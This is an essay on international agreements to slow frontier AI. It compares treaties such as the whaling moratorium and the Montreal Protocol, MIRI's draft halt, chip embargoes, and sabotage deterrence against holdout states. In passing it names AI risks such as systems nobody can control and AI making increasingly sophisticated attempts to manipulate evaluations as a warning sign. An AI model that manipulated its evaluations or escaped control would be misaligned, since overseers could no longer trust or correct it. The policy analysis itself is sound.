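| | Whaling moratorium | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| How a state becomes bound | Other members can outvote it, unless it objects | It ratifies the treaty |
| Can a member exempt itself? | Yes | No, it has to leave |
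| Countries now acting outside the limits | Norway, Iceland, Japan | India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea |
| Main pressure on outsiders | Fishing rights and trade | Nuclear fuel, reactors and alliances |
| Why holdouts persist | Small industries and national pride | Fear of their enemies |
| Harm from one holdout | A limited number of dead whales | Danger mainly to its neighbours |

The right to object let the Commission adopt a much stricter rule than the whaling countries would have accepted. It also kept Norway in the Commission, and Norway still reports its catch there. An AI agreement could offer similar exemptions to states far from the frontier in return for reporting and inspections, but exempting a frontier developer would be much more dangerous.

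Partial restraint works for whales because each country's catch adds to the total. Suppose a population of 100,000 whales grows by 2% a year when nobody hunts it. A holdout that kills 418 a year reduces the growth from 2,000 whales to about 1,600, but the population still recovers. If ten countries each killed 418, it would shrink. Every country that stops therefore helps, whatever the others do. Some AI risks may add up in the same way, such as the risk from criminals with access to a hacking tool, but the danger of a system that nobody can control does not.

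Like whaling, AI development depends on large equipment that is hard to hide. Inspectors can find a big data centre, much as observers can board a factory ship. But the Soviet example shows that members can still cheat on a large scale if nobody checks. Few countries have the equipment, and most of them depend on trade with the United States.

But a whaling fleet of fixed size catches roughly the same number of whales each year, while a fixed stock of chips could achieve almost three times as much each year as the year before if training methods keep improving at the rate estimated earlier. Members of the Commission could also wait decades for the holdouts to lose interest, and whale populations can recover from a bad season. Members of an AI halt might have only a year or two before an outsider overtook them, and they could not undo the release of a dangerous model.

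Commercial incentives differ even more. Restraint by most countries should have helped the remaining whalers by leaving them more whales and fewer competitors, but they had too few customers to benefit. A company that kept improving its AI during a halt would soon have the best product in a growing market. Unlike any whaling company, it could also offer its government a possible military advantage over the states that had stopped.

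## What can members do about states that stay out?

Members can refuse to sell chips to a state outside the agreement, close their markets to its AI, reward it for joining, or threaten to sabotage its projects. These measures could probably hold back a small state for several years. They would be less reliable against a rich ally, and nobody has found a safe way to force a nuclear power to comply.

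The most detailed plan is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

### How an outsider could undermine a halt

MIRI expects some states to stay out at first. The greatest danger is that one of them builds superintelligence, but MIRI also lists other ways they could cause harm:

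- They could host secret research for members that wanted to cheat.
- They could recruit AI researchers from member states. Few people can advance the frontier, so even a handful of moves would matter.
- They could develop better chips and algorithms, which would reduce the size of data centre that a dangerous project needs.
- If one of them rushed to build superintelligence, members might abandon the agreement and join the race.
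- They could develop a stronger model than any in the member states, which would be more dangerous to run.
- Their companies could undercut members' companies, which have to pay for compliance. Companies on both sides would then lobby against joining.
- Members would have to pay to monitor even harmless outsiders.

The monitoring would cost each member most at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the expense. MIRI therefore wants the United States and China to join first and do much of the early work.

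### What the draft agreement would do

Under a council initially run by the United States and China, members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Members would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take around two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

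Members could normally sell AI chips to each other, but they would not sell outsiders the chips or the machines for making them. Selling these machines to another member would require the whole council's consent, because a state could join, build chip factories and then leave. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, could accept inspections through a side agreement without signing the main agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

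The embargo could extend well beyond AI. Members would need permission to sell an outsider any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in almost all modern phones and laptops. This would put much more pressure on holdouts, but it could also hurt many people who have nothing to do with AI.

The draft would also ban members and their citizens from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing prohibited research anywhere. MIRI wants researchers to know that they risk arrest even if they move to a non-member state. MIRI also proposes offering them paid work in safer fields, which would make them more expensive for a holdout to hire.

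States that join would get access to the members' supervised computing clusters for useful applications, and poorer ones would also get technical and financial help. Members would ban imports of AI services from states that stay out. The ban could be hard to sustain during a halt, because businesses in member states would want an outsider's model if it became better than the members' models.

A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice and doesn't require a departing state to give up or disable equipment.

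### Protective actions

If members had credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence, the draft would let them take "protective actions". These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, members would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

A state that took such action would have to explain it publicly, limit the harm to civilians and stop once the threat ended. It could not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but a target that had never joined would have made no such promise.

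The council would review each action afterwards, but it decides by consensus. As long as the United States and China were its only members, either could block a finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues argue that states would consider force anyway, so clear rules would strengthen deterrence and limit abuse. Their precedents include Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. They say such precedents show only that a measure is feasible, not that it will work.

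Force has a mixed record of stopping nuclear programmes. Israel destroyed a secret reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it. But after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret weapons programme. Iran replaced the centrifuges it lost to Stuxnet and continued enriching uranium.

A large data centre is an easier target than a buried enrichment plant, but destroying it would not destroy copies of the model weights stored elsewhere or what the researchers know. A strike would therefore achieve most if an embargo also stopped the state from replacing its chips.

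### Agreements that allow frontier training

Two other proposals ask less of the states that join, because they would regulate frontier AI without halting it.

In 2024, Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, under which an international agency would set safety standards and check whether each country enforced them. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that passed. These chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips, so the embargo would be much narrower than MIRI's. Belfield expects members to enforce the embargo because they would not want an unregulated "compute haven", like a tax haven, to undercut their own rules.

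He would phase in the controls, starting with a registry that gives each chip a unique identity. Later chips could help prove their location by answering a coded message quickly enough to show that they haven't been moved abroad. They could also be designed to slow down or stop unless a digital licence is regularly renewed, which would let members limit or disable chips they had already sold.

Belfield also relies on countries having to keep buying new chips, which they would have much less need to do under a halt.

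*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only if they accepted audits of their models, security and management. If government safety institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to pause the project. The treaty would need both the United States and China.

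Scholefield and colleagues favour attracting other states with trade incentives and a share of the benefits of AI. They discuss a proposal by Robert Trager and others under which a state would lose its certification if it failed to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. A state outside the system would therefore lose access to more markets each time another state joined.

A conditional treaty may attract more members than a halt because companies can keep improving their models until auditors find a problem. But it leaves little time to deal with outsiders if they find one. Members would have to pause suddenly, while a holdout close behind them carried on.

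### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that powerful states could restrain each other without first negotiating a treaty, by threatening to sabotage any rival project that might lead to dominance or loss of control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction.

The threats would escalate from spying to secretly corrupting training runs, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally to physical strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes would probably be unnecessary. They want states to explain these steps to each other in advance and build large data centres far from cities. States could also accept inspections, so that rivals don't attack a data centre that only runs ordinary services.

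They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would prohibit, and because states will break treaties that have no verification or threat of force. MIRI's draft includes both, so the two plans are closer than they first appear.

Having more rivals makes a dangerous project more likely to be stopped, because any one of them could stop it, but it also raises the risk of a mistaken attack. Suppose each rival independently has a 50% chance of detecting and stopping a dangerous project, and a 5% chance of attacking a harmless one by mistake. Going from one rival to four would raise the chance of stopping a dangerous project from 50% to 94%, and the risk of an attack on a harmless one from 5% to 19%.

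Tan explains why ordinary nuclear deterrence does not carry over to AI. A state that can retaliate is fairly safe if it waits, so in Tan's model it strikes first only if the value of winning is at least

(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

I is the cost of attacking, π is the chance the attack succeeds, and D is the damage if it fails. If I = 1, π = 0.5 and D = 10, the threshold is 12, and doubling D raises it to 22. In Tan's AI race, waiting is no safer than acting, so the threshold is 2 for any D. Sabotage could make waiting safer, but only if states discovered a rival's project before it was finished.

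*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, says that stability requires each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects. That may describe the United States and China, but most holdouts could not credibly threaten either country. For them, such an arrangement would be coercion by stronger states rather than mutual deterrence.

States may also disagree about which projects are dangerous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum objected in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that sabotage deters only leaders who already believe their rivals would carry it out. They expected any such deterrence to be temporary because better chips and algorithms would keep changing what a dangerous project needs. But they accepted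 that an unrestrained race could also escalate into war.

### Did trade bans save the ozone layer?

The Montreal Protocol is the best historical test of trade measures against outsiders. Governments adopted it in 1987 to limit CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. It now has 198 members, including every UN member state.

The treaty combined three ways of encouraging states to join:

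- **A participation threshold.** It took effect only after at least 11 members with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had joined. This happened in time for the planned start in January 1989.
- **Trade bans.** Members stopped importing CFCs from outsiders in 1990. By 1993 they had also banned CFC exports to outsiders and imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.
- **Money and time.** Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund to pay for their switch to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined.

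The dates when countries joined do not show which of these mattered most. Mexico joined in 1988, before the trade bans or the fund. Brazil joined in March 1990, after the import ban began but before members agreed on the fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had insisted on financial help. South Korea, which exported cars and electronics and did not depend on the fund, joined in 1992 as the ban on products approached.

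The economist Scott Barrett gives much of the credit to the trade bans, because staying out meant losing more trade as more countries joined. But China and India are good evidence that the fund mattered too. The bans probably did more to persuade exporters, and the fund did more to persuade poorer countries with large home markets.

Self-interest made both tools more effective. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, even if no other country acted. Companies were also developing substitutes, so countries could give up CFCs without giving up refrigerators. Countries that joined an AI halt would have no equally good substitute, although supervised access to existing models would help.

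The participation threshold would need to change for AI. By Epoch AI's estimates, the United States has enough of the world's recently added AI compute to meet a two-thirds threshold by itself. The threshold would have to be above roughly 90% to make China's membership essential.

Members of the Protocol also considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. They decided that this was not feasible. A ban on an outsider's AI services would face the same problem, because customs officers could not tell whether someone had used a prohibited model to design a car or a drug.

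### Small states, rich allies and nuclear powers

**A small state** would be the easiest to hold back. With 1,000 H100s, it would need about 95 years to complete the 10²⁷-operation run from the earlier examples. After three years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate, it could reach the same capability in about four years. With 10,000 H100s, the same progress would cut the time from over nine years to five months.

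Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, but are unsure whether they could find one with 1,000. Denying chips to states that stay out would therefore work for several years, and for longer if the research ban slowed algorithmic progress. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, but it had its own uranium and has no comparable source of advanced chips.

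**A rich ally** could be hard to pressure even if it relies on imported chips. Suppose France refused to stop the AI company Mistral. Goods move freely within the European Union, so members could not easily deny chips to France while selling them to its neighbours. They might have to embargo the whole EU, including the Netherlands, whose lithography machines they need. If members banned imports of Mistral's products, the company would still have a large home market.

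Offering holdouts better terms would probably be more effective than threatening them. France might accept limits in return for guaranteed access to the best existing models, supervised compute and a seat on the council. The UAE would be easier to persuade, because it depends on American chips and protection.

**A nuclear power** could be vulnerable to an embargo, but members could not safely use force against it. India and Russia both depend on foreign chips, so cutting off their supply would work if China took part. China can make enough chips for one or two frontier projects, and MIRI's draft includes no peaceful way to stop China if it refuses to join.

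An attack on a nuclear power's data centres might escalate. Katzke and Futerman warn that an attacker could launch a conventional strike or cyberattack, gambling that it would not bring nuclear retaliation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that a government that feared for its survival might also accept some risk of nuclear war to stop an American project.

### Would outsiders accept the rules?

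States that never agreed to a halt could fairly question its members' right to enforce it on them, because a treaty does not normally bind countries that have not signed it. Scher and colleagues base protective actions on the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, so governments would probably dispute a strike on a data centre that had not yet produced a dangerous model.

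Belfield thinks large chip importers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia could resent limits on what they may buy.

MIRI's draft is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because its training limits would apply to the United States and China as well as everyone else. But those two countries would run the council. Adding members to it could make it more legitimate, but each new member would get a veto, which would make it harder to act against a holdout.

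### Denying China chips while asking it to join

MIRI's draft needs China as a founding member, while the United States uses chip controls mainly against China. Supporters can argue that the controls keep China further behind and give Washington something to trade in negotiations. But the controls could also make China suspect that a proposed halt was another attempt to preserve America's lead.

The Montreal Protocol's trade bans ended for any country that joined. American chip controls offer China no similar way out, so they weaken China without giving it a reason to accept restraint. Belfield thinks his proposed agreement could give it one by letting it buy advanced chips if it met the agency's standards. He still considers an agreement among American allies more likely at first, because of China's anger over the controls and Western fears of espionage.

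The United States could keep its export controls during negotiations while promising to lift them for chips in monitored data centres. China would get more computing power for permitted uses, and inspectors could see how it used those chips. China's reluctance to approve imports of Nvidia's H200 suggests it would want more than chips in return, perhaps including equal control over the agreement.

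The United States would also worry that China might leave the agreement and keep the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that each side could install switches that let it disable the other's clusters, or that chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Drawing on a 2024 study, they estimate that secure versions of these controls would take two to five years to develop. Until then, the United States would have to rely on inspectors and on the threat of consequences if China expelled them.

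## Does a slowdown need nearly every country to join?

A slowdown needs to include, or hold back, every state that could reach the frontier before the slowdown ends. For a halt of one or two years, that probably means the United States and China. A halt of five years would have to cover several more states, and one lasting decades would have to cover nearly every state. If members slow down without stopping, they may never need to include the slowest outsiders, because those states may never catch up.

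### How long until the first outsider catches up?

Suppose an outsider is L months behind the frontier and advances at a fraction v of the frontier's pre-agreement speed. If the members halt, the outsider catches up in L/v months. An outsider eight months behind would take eight months at full speed (v = 1) and 32 months at a quarter of that speed.

If the members instead slow to a fraction g of their earlier speed, the outsider takes longer to catch up, needing L/(v − g) months. It never catches up if v is at most g.

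A halt can hold only until the fastest outsider catches up. If three states outside it would need 7, 24 and 60 months, members have seven months. Persuading the two slower states to join would add no time, while persuading the fastest would add 17 months. An agreement with 190 members could therefore fail sooner than one with two, if the larger one left out a state that could catch up faster.

The table applies the formula to some illustrative cases. China's seven-month lag is an assumption from Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Scher and colleagues expect the next closest actor to catch up in a "couple of years", and the middle power's numbers are guesses that match this estimate.

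| Fastest outsider | L | v | Catch-up time if members halt | If members drop to half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, still getting chips and copying models | 7 | 1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| China, largely cut off from both | 7 | 0.5 | 14 months | Never |
| A middle power, with China inside | 18 | 0.75 | 24 months | 72 months |
| A thief with tens of thousands of chips | 0 | 0.1 | None | Starts level, then falls behind |

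A theft sets L to zero, so during a halt the thief catches up immediately. How far it then pulls ahead depends on v. After a year, the thief in the table would be ahead by about five weeks of progress at the old speed. If China stole the weights and kept moving at full speed, it would be ahead by a year of progress.

Catch-up time can overstate how much time members gain for safety work. At half speed, members take 14 months to do what would once have taken seven, so they gain only seven months. If an outsider moves at the frontier's old speed, members gain exactly L months before it catches up, whether they halt or pace. Pacing gains more than halting only if the outsider is slower than that. Against the middle power in the table, a halt gains 24 months and half speed gains 36.

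If China stayed out and kept developing AI at full speed, members would gain seven months, less than the year or two that Amodei hopes for. If chip controls and better security kept China at half speed, members could also slow to half speed. Over the next two years, they would gain one year and keep their whole lead.

These results depend heavily on v, which nobody knows and which would change over time. If the middle power's speed were 0.9 instead of 0.75, it would catch members moving at half speed in 45 months instead of 72. AI assistance could also make an outsider faster than the frontier used to be. At twice the frontier's old speed, China would catch halted members in three and a half months.

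### Leaving before an outsider draws level

Members may want to resume development while they are still ahead. Finke considers an outsider that has bought enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and begun building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke recommends letting members withdraw with four months' notice. If China were outside the agreement and developing AI at full speed, a member that wanted to stay ahead would have to give notice three months after a halt began.

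Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Even then, members might be able to leave under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider close to overtaking the members could qualify. This seems doubtful, because the rule excludes changes the parties foresaw, and anyone negotiating an AI halt would foresee this one.

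### What the test ban and Kyoto required

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, shows how a minimum participation clause can go wrong. It bans all nuclear explosions but takes effect only after 44 named states ratify it. These are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors.

Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force, although more than 175 states have ratified it. Nine of the 44 are missing:

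- India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed.
- The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran signed but have not ratified.
- Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Britain, China and Russia had wanted a rule that covered India, Pakistan and Israel. India objected that the others were trying to coerce it, and refused to sign. The reactor criterion also gave a veto to countries that nobody suspected of wanting a bomb. Colombia, for example, did not ratify until 2008.

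Requiring many states to ratify is risky even if all of them are willing. If each of 44 states were 99% likely to ratify, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them would ratify is 64%. In practice, one state's refusal makes others more likely to refuse. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and many observers believe China is waiting for the United States. Pakistan has said it won't sign before India does.

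The test ban has still had some effect. North Korea was the only state known to have tested a nuclear bomb between the end of 1998 and 2025, and a worldwide network of sensors already monitors for explosions. But members can't demand on-site inspections until the treaty is in force. An AI halt in the same position would be much weaker, because training runs don't produce seismic waves that sensors could detect.

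The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, set a minimum share of emissions instead of listing the countries that had to join. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 55 states, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36% and Russia 17%, so no single country could block the treaty at first. After the United States rejected it in 2001, the remaining industrialised countries accounted for 64%, and the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia obtained more generous credit for its forests and the European Union's support for joining the World Trade Organization. It ratified in 2004, and the treaty took effect in February 2005.

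Under a rule like Kyoto's, a state has a veto if its share is larger than 100% minus the threshold. Each refusal reduces that margin and can give another state a veto. If the rule were applied to the AI compute added since 2022, an 80% threshold would give a veto only to the United States, while a 95% threshold would give one to any state with more than 5%, including China.

Compute is also an imperfect guide to which states must join. A state with 1% of the world's AI chips would have no veto under either threshold, but it might reach a frozen frontier within a few years. Negotiators could instead require that every state that could catch up before the agreement is due to end be a member. They would have to agree on which states those are, and a state might exaggerate its abilities to get a veto.

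The 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons from Latin America shows how an agreement can prevent a single state from blocking it. The treaty was to take effect once every state in the region had joined, but any state that ratified could waive this condition for itself. In 1969 it took effect among the states that had waived the condition. Brazil and Chile ratified without the waiver, so the treaty did not bind them until 1994. A similar clause would let the United States and China start an AI agreement immediately, while more cautious states waited for their neighbours to join.

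### Could the democracies start without China?

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that if the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would continue. He thought AI was too valuable for them to give up, and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop without a way to enforce it. By September he wanted democratic governments to try, though only "to the extent this is possible". He also wrote that the three steps of his plan need not happen strictly in order, so the democracies could coordinate before China agreed to anything.

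Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the same essay called for Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. In the formula, these measures would reduce v, which makes it safer to slow down without China.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could slow its AI development without losing its advantage. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American laboratory could therefore slow to about 53% of its full speed, matching the Chinese laboratory's speed, without being caught.

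Some evidence suggests otherwise. If Chinese developers had been that slow, their lag would have grown by nearly six months every year, but since 2023 it has moved between 4 and 14 months without a steady increase. Copying may have made up much of the difference, a risk Parrack acknowledges. China could also pool its chips. If three equal Chinese laboratories merged, the American laboratory's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times.

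Parrack also argues that the United States would keep an advantage even if China caught up. At equal capability, it could still run about nine times as many AI workers as China. If each country spent half of China's total compute on research, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that AI research could accelerate sharply in 2027 and 2028, and that Chinese chipmakers will still be behind then. A slowdown may also sacrifice little speed, since safety failures have already set OpenAI back weeks or months through forced pauses and a cancelled release.

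All this is more reassuring about the balance of power than about losing control of an AI system, because a Chinese developer could lose control of one even with a ninth as many chips as America. A coalition without China can delay the world's first uncontrollable system only until China would have built one by itself. An essay from the Toda Peace Institute makes a similar objection to Amodei's coalition of democracies and calls for global rules.

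*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) applies the point to companies. Leicht thinks the world would face almost as much risk as before if even one major developer defected from an industry consensus. This is probably right if the defector is close to the frontier, but too pessimistic if it is a year behind.

Campaigners for a full pause generally agree that China has to take part. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which says China must sign the international treaty it wants. The post estimates that the more concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect America's race with China by only 1–2%. Companies could therefore meet those demands even if China did not join, but meeting them would not slow AI much.

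### What Chinese officials and scientists say

China's government has rejected the American calls for a slowdown but agrees that AI could get out of control. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for the "open and inclusive development" of AI.

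The next day, when a reporter asked again about the calls for a slowdown, Guo said that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that China supports the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. China had just published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates its list of risks and recommends countermeasures.

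Castillo and Chan's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, used similar language, calling for faster work on "a system for preventing and managing AI security risks". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that at the White House on 24 September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs. Trump had said eleven days earlier that "whoever wins AI, wins". The White House said the two leaders did agree to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

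Some leading Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, signed a joint statement with Western researchers in Beijing. It proposed red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval. That rule would restrain automated AI research, which also worries Amodei. But these scientists do not set Chinese policy, and no Chinese official has publicly offered to limit capabilities.

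China's official position also favours wide membership. China prefers to work through the United Nations, which gives developing countries a voice and avoids an agreement that Washington designs with its allies. This preference could also be a way to agree in principle while postponing any limit, since a text that needs the consent of nearly every state would take years to write.

Singer thinks China is refusing more out of fear of American containment than from a permanent view, and that it may change its mind as Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Chip controls make that fear worse. In the illustration above, the controls add seven months to a halt without China, but the halt would last 24 months if China joined. If the controls were certain to keep China out, dropping them would lengthen the expected halt only if China then had at least a 41% chance of joining.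 Nobody can estimate that chance well, and Guo's answers suggest it is low now.

### Starting small, without trust

Scher and colleagues' plan starts with the US and China, and supplier states join later. Finke's scenario also starts small, with China and all the members of NATO. That includes the Netherlands but leaves out Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the UAE. Finke expects the members to put pressure on everyone else, because the danger affects all of humanity.

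As an earlier step, IFP suggests that the United States and China use their existing dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways of verifying them. Countries with national AI institutes would do similar work together. None of them would have to slow down yet, but a later agreement would take less time to negotiate.

Governments may already agree enough to adopt narrow rules. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that governments worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. South Korea and China both use about 10²⁶ operations as a reference point for the most advanced systems. The article recommends starting with shared thresholds, testing before release, and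 reporting serious incidents within about 72 hours. States could accept all of these without slowing AI development, so they would not have to worry much about which countries stayed out.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that rivals should negotiate when to slow down, because they are unlikely to agree on a permanent speed limit. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing much more AI research by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, or unusual jumps in computing use. If these signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, each side would have to slow or pause specified work. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice.

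A brake of this kind would need fewer members than a permanent limit, because it would last for less time. But it would apply when AI progress was fastest, and if the outsiders had the same AI assistance, they would be advancing fast too. The two governments might also disagree about whether a warning sign had appeared, which would be hard to settle quickly.

The Financial Action Task Force sets rules against money laundering. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, partly because banks are wary of places on its blacklist. A small group can therefore set rules for nearly everyone if it controls something that outsiders need, as AI chip suppliers do.

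### Six weeks, two years or a decade

Who must join a slowdown depends on how long it is meant to last. Anthropic needed nobody else's agreement to delay its latest model by six weeks. Over the year or two that Amodei wants, a halt would need China's participation, but pacing might work without China if chip controls and security were good enough.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement that members could extend by two years. If members halted, the middle power in the table, moving at 75% of the old speed, would catch up with them long before the five years ended. If they kept moving at 45% of their old speed, catching up would take the full five years. Finke's proposal is closer to this slowdown than to a halt, because it limits only training compute, and developers could still improve their data and algorithms.

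Over longer periods, almost any state could undermine a slowdown. If training keeps getting more efficient at the usual rate, a frontier run that takes 350,000 H100s today would take about 1,900 after five years. Scher and colleagues doubt that intelligence agencies could reliably find a data centre much smaller than that. After ten years, the run would take fewer than a dozen chips, which is hard to believe, but even at half the rate of improvement it would take only about 1,900. A decade-long halt would therefore need either nearly every government to police its own territory or strict limits on AI research everywhere.

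The members would not need all these states to join on the first day. A state that needs five years to catch up has to join, or lose its supply of chips, within that time. Members could therefore recruit outsiders in order of how soon they could catch up, starting with China, then countries such as South Korea, the UAE and France. They would do better to make their offers early, because each state can ask for more as it gets closer to the frontier.
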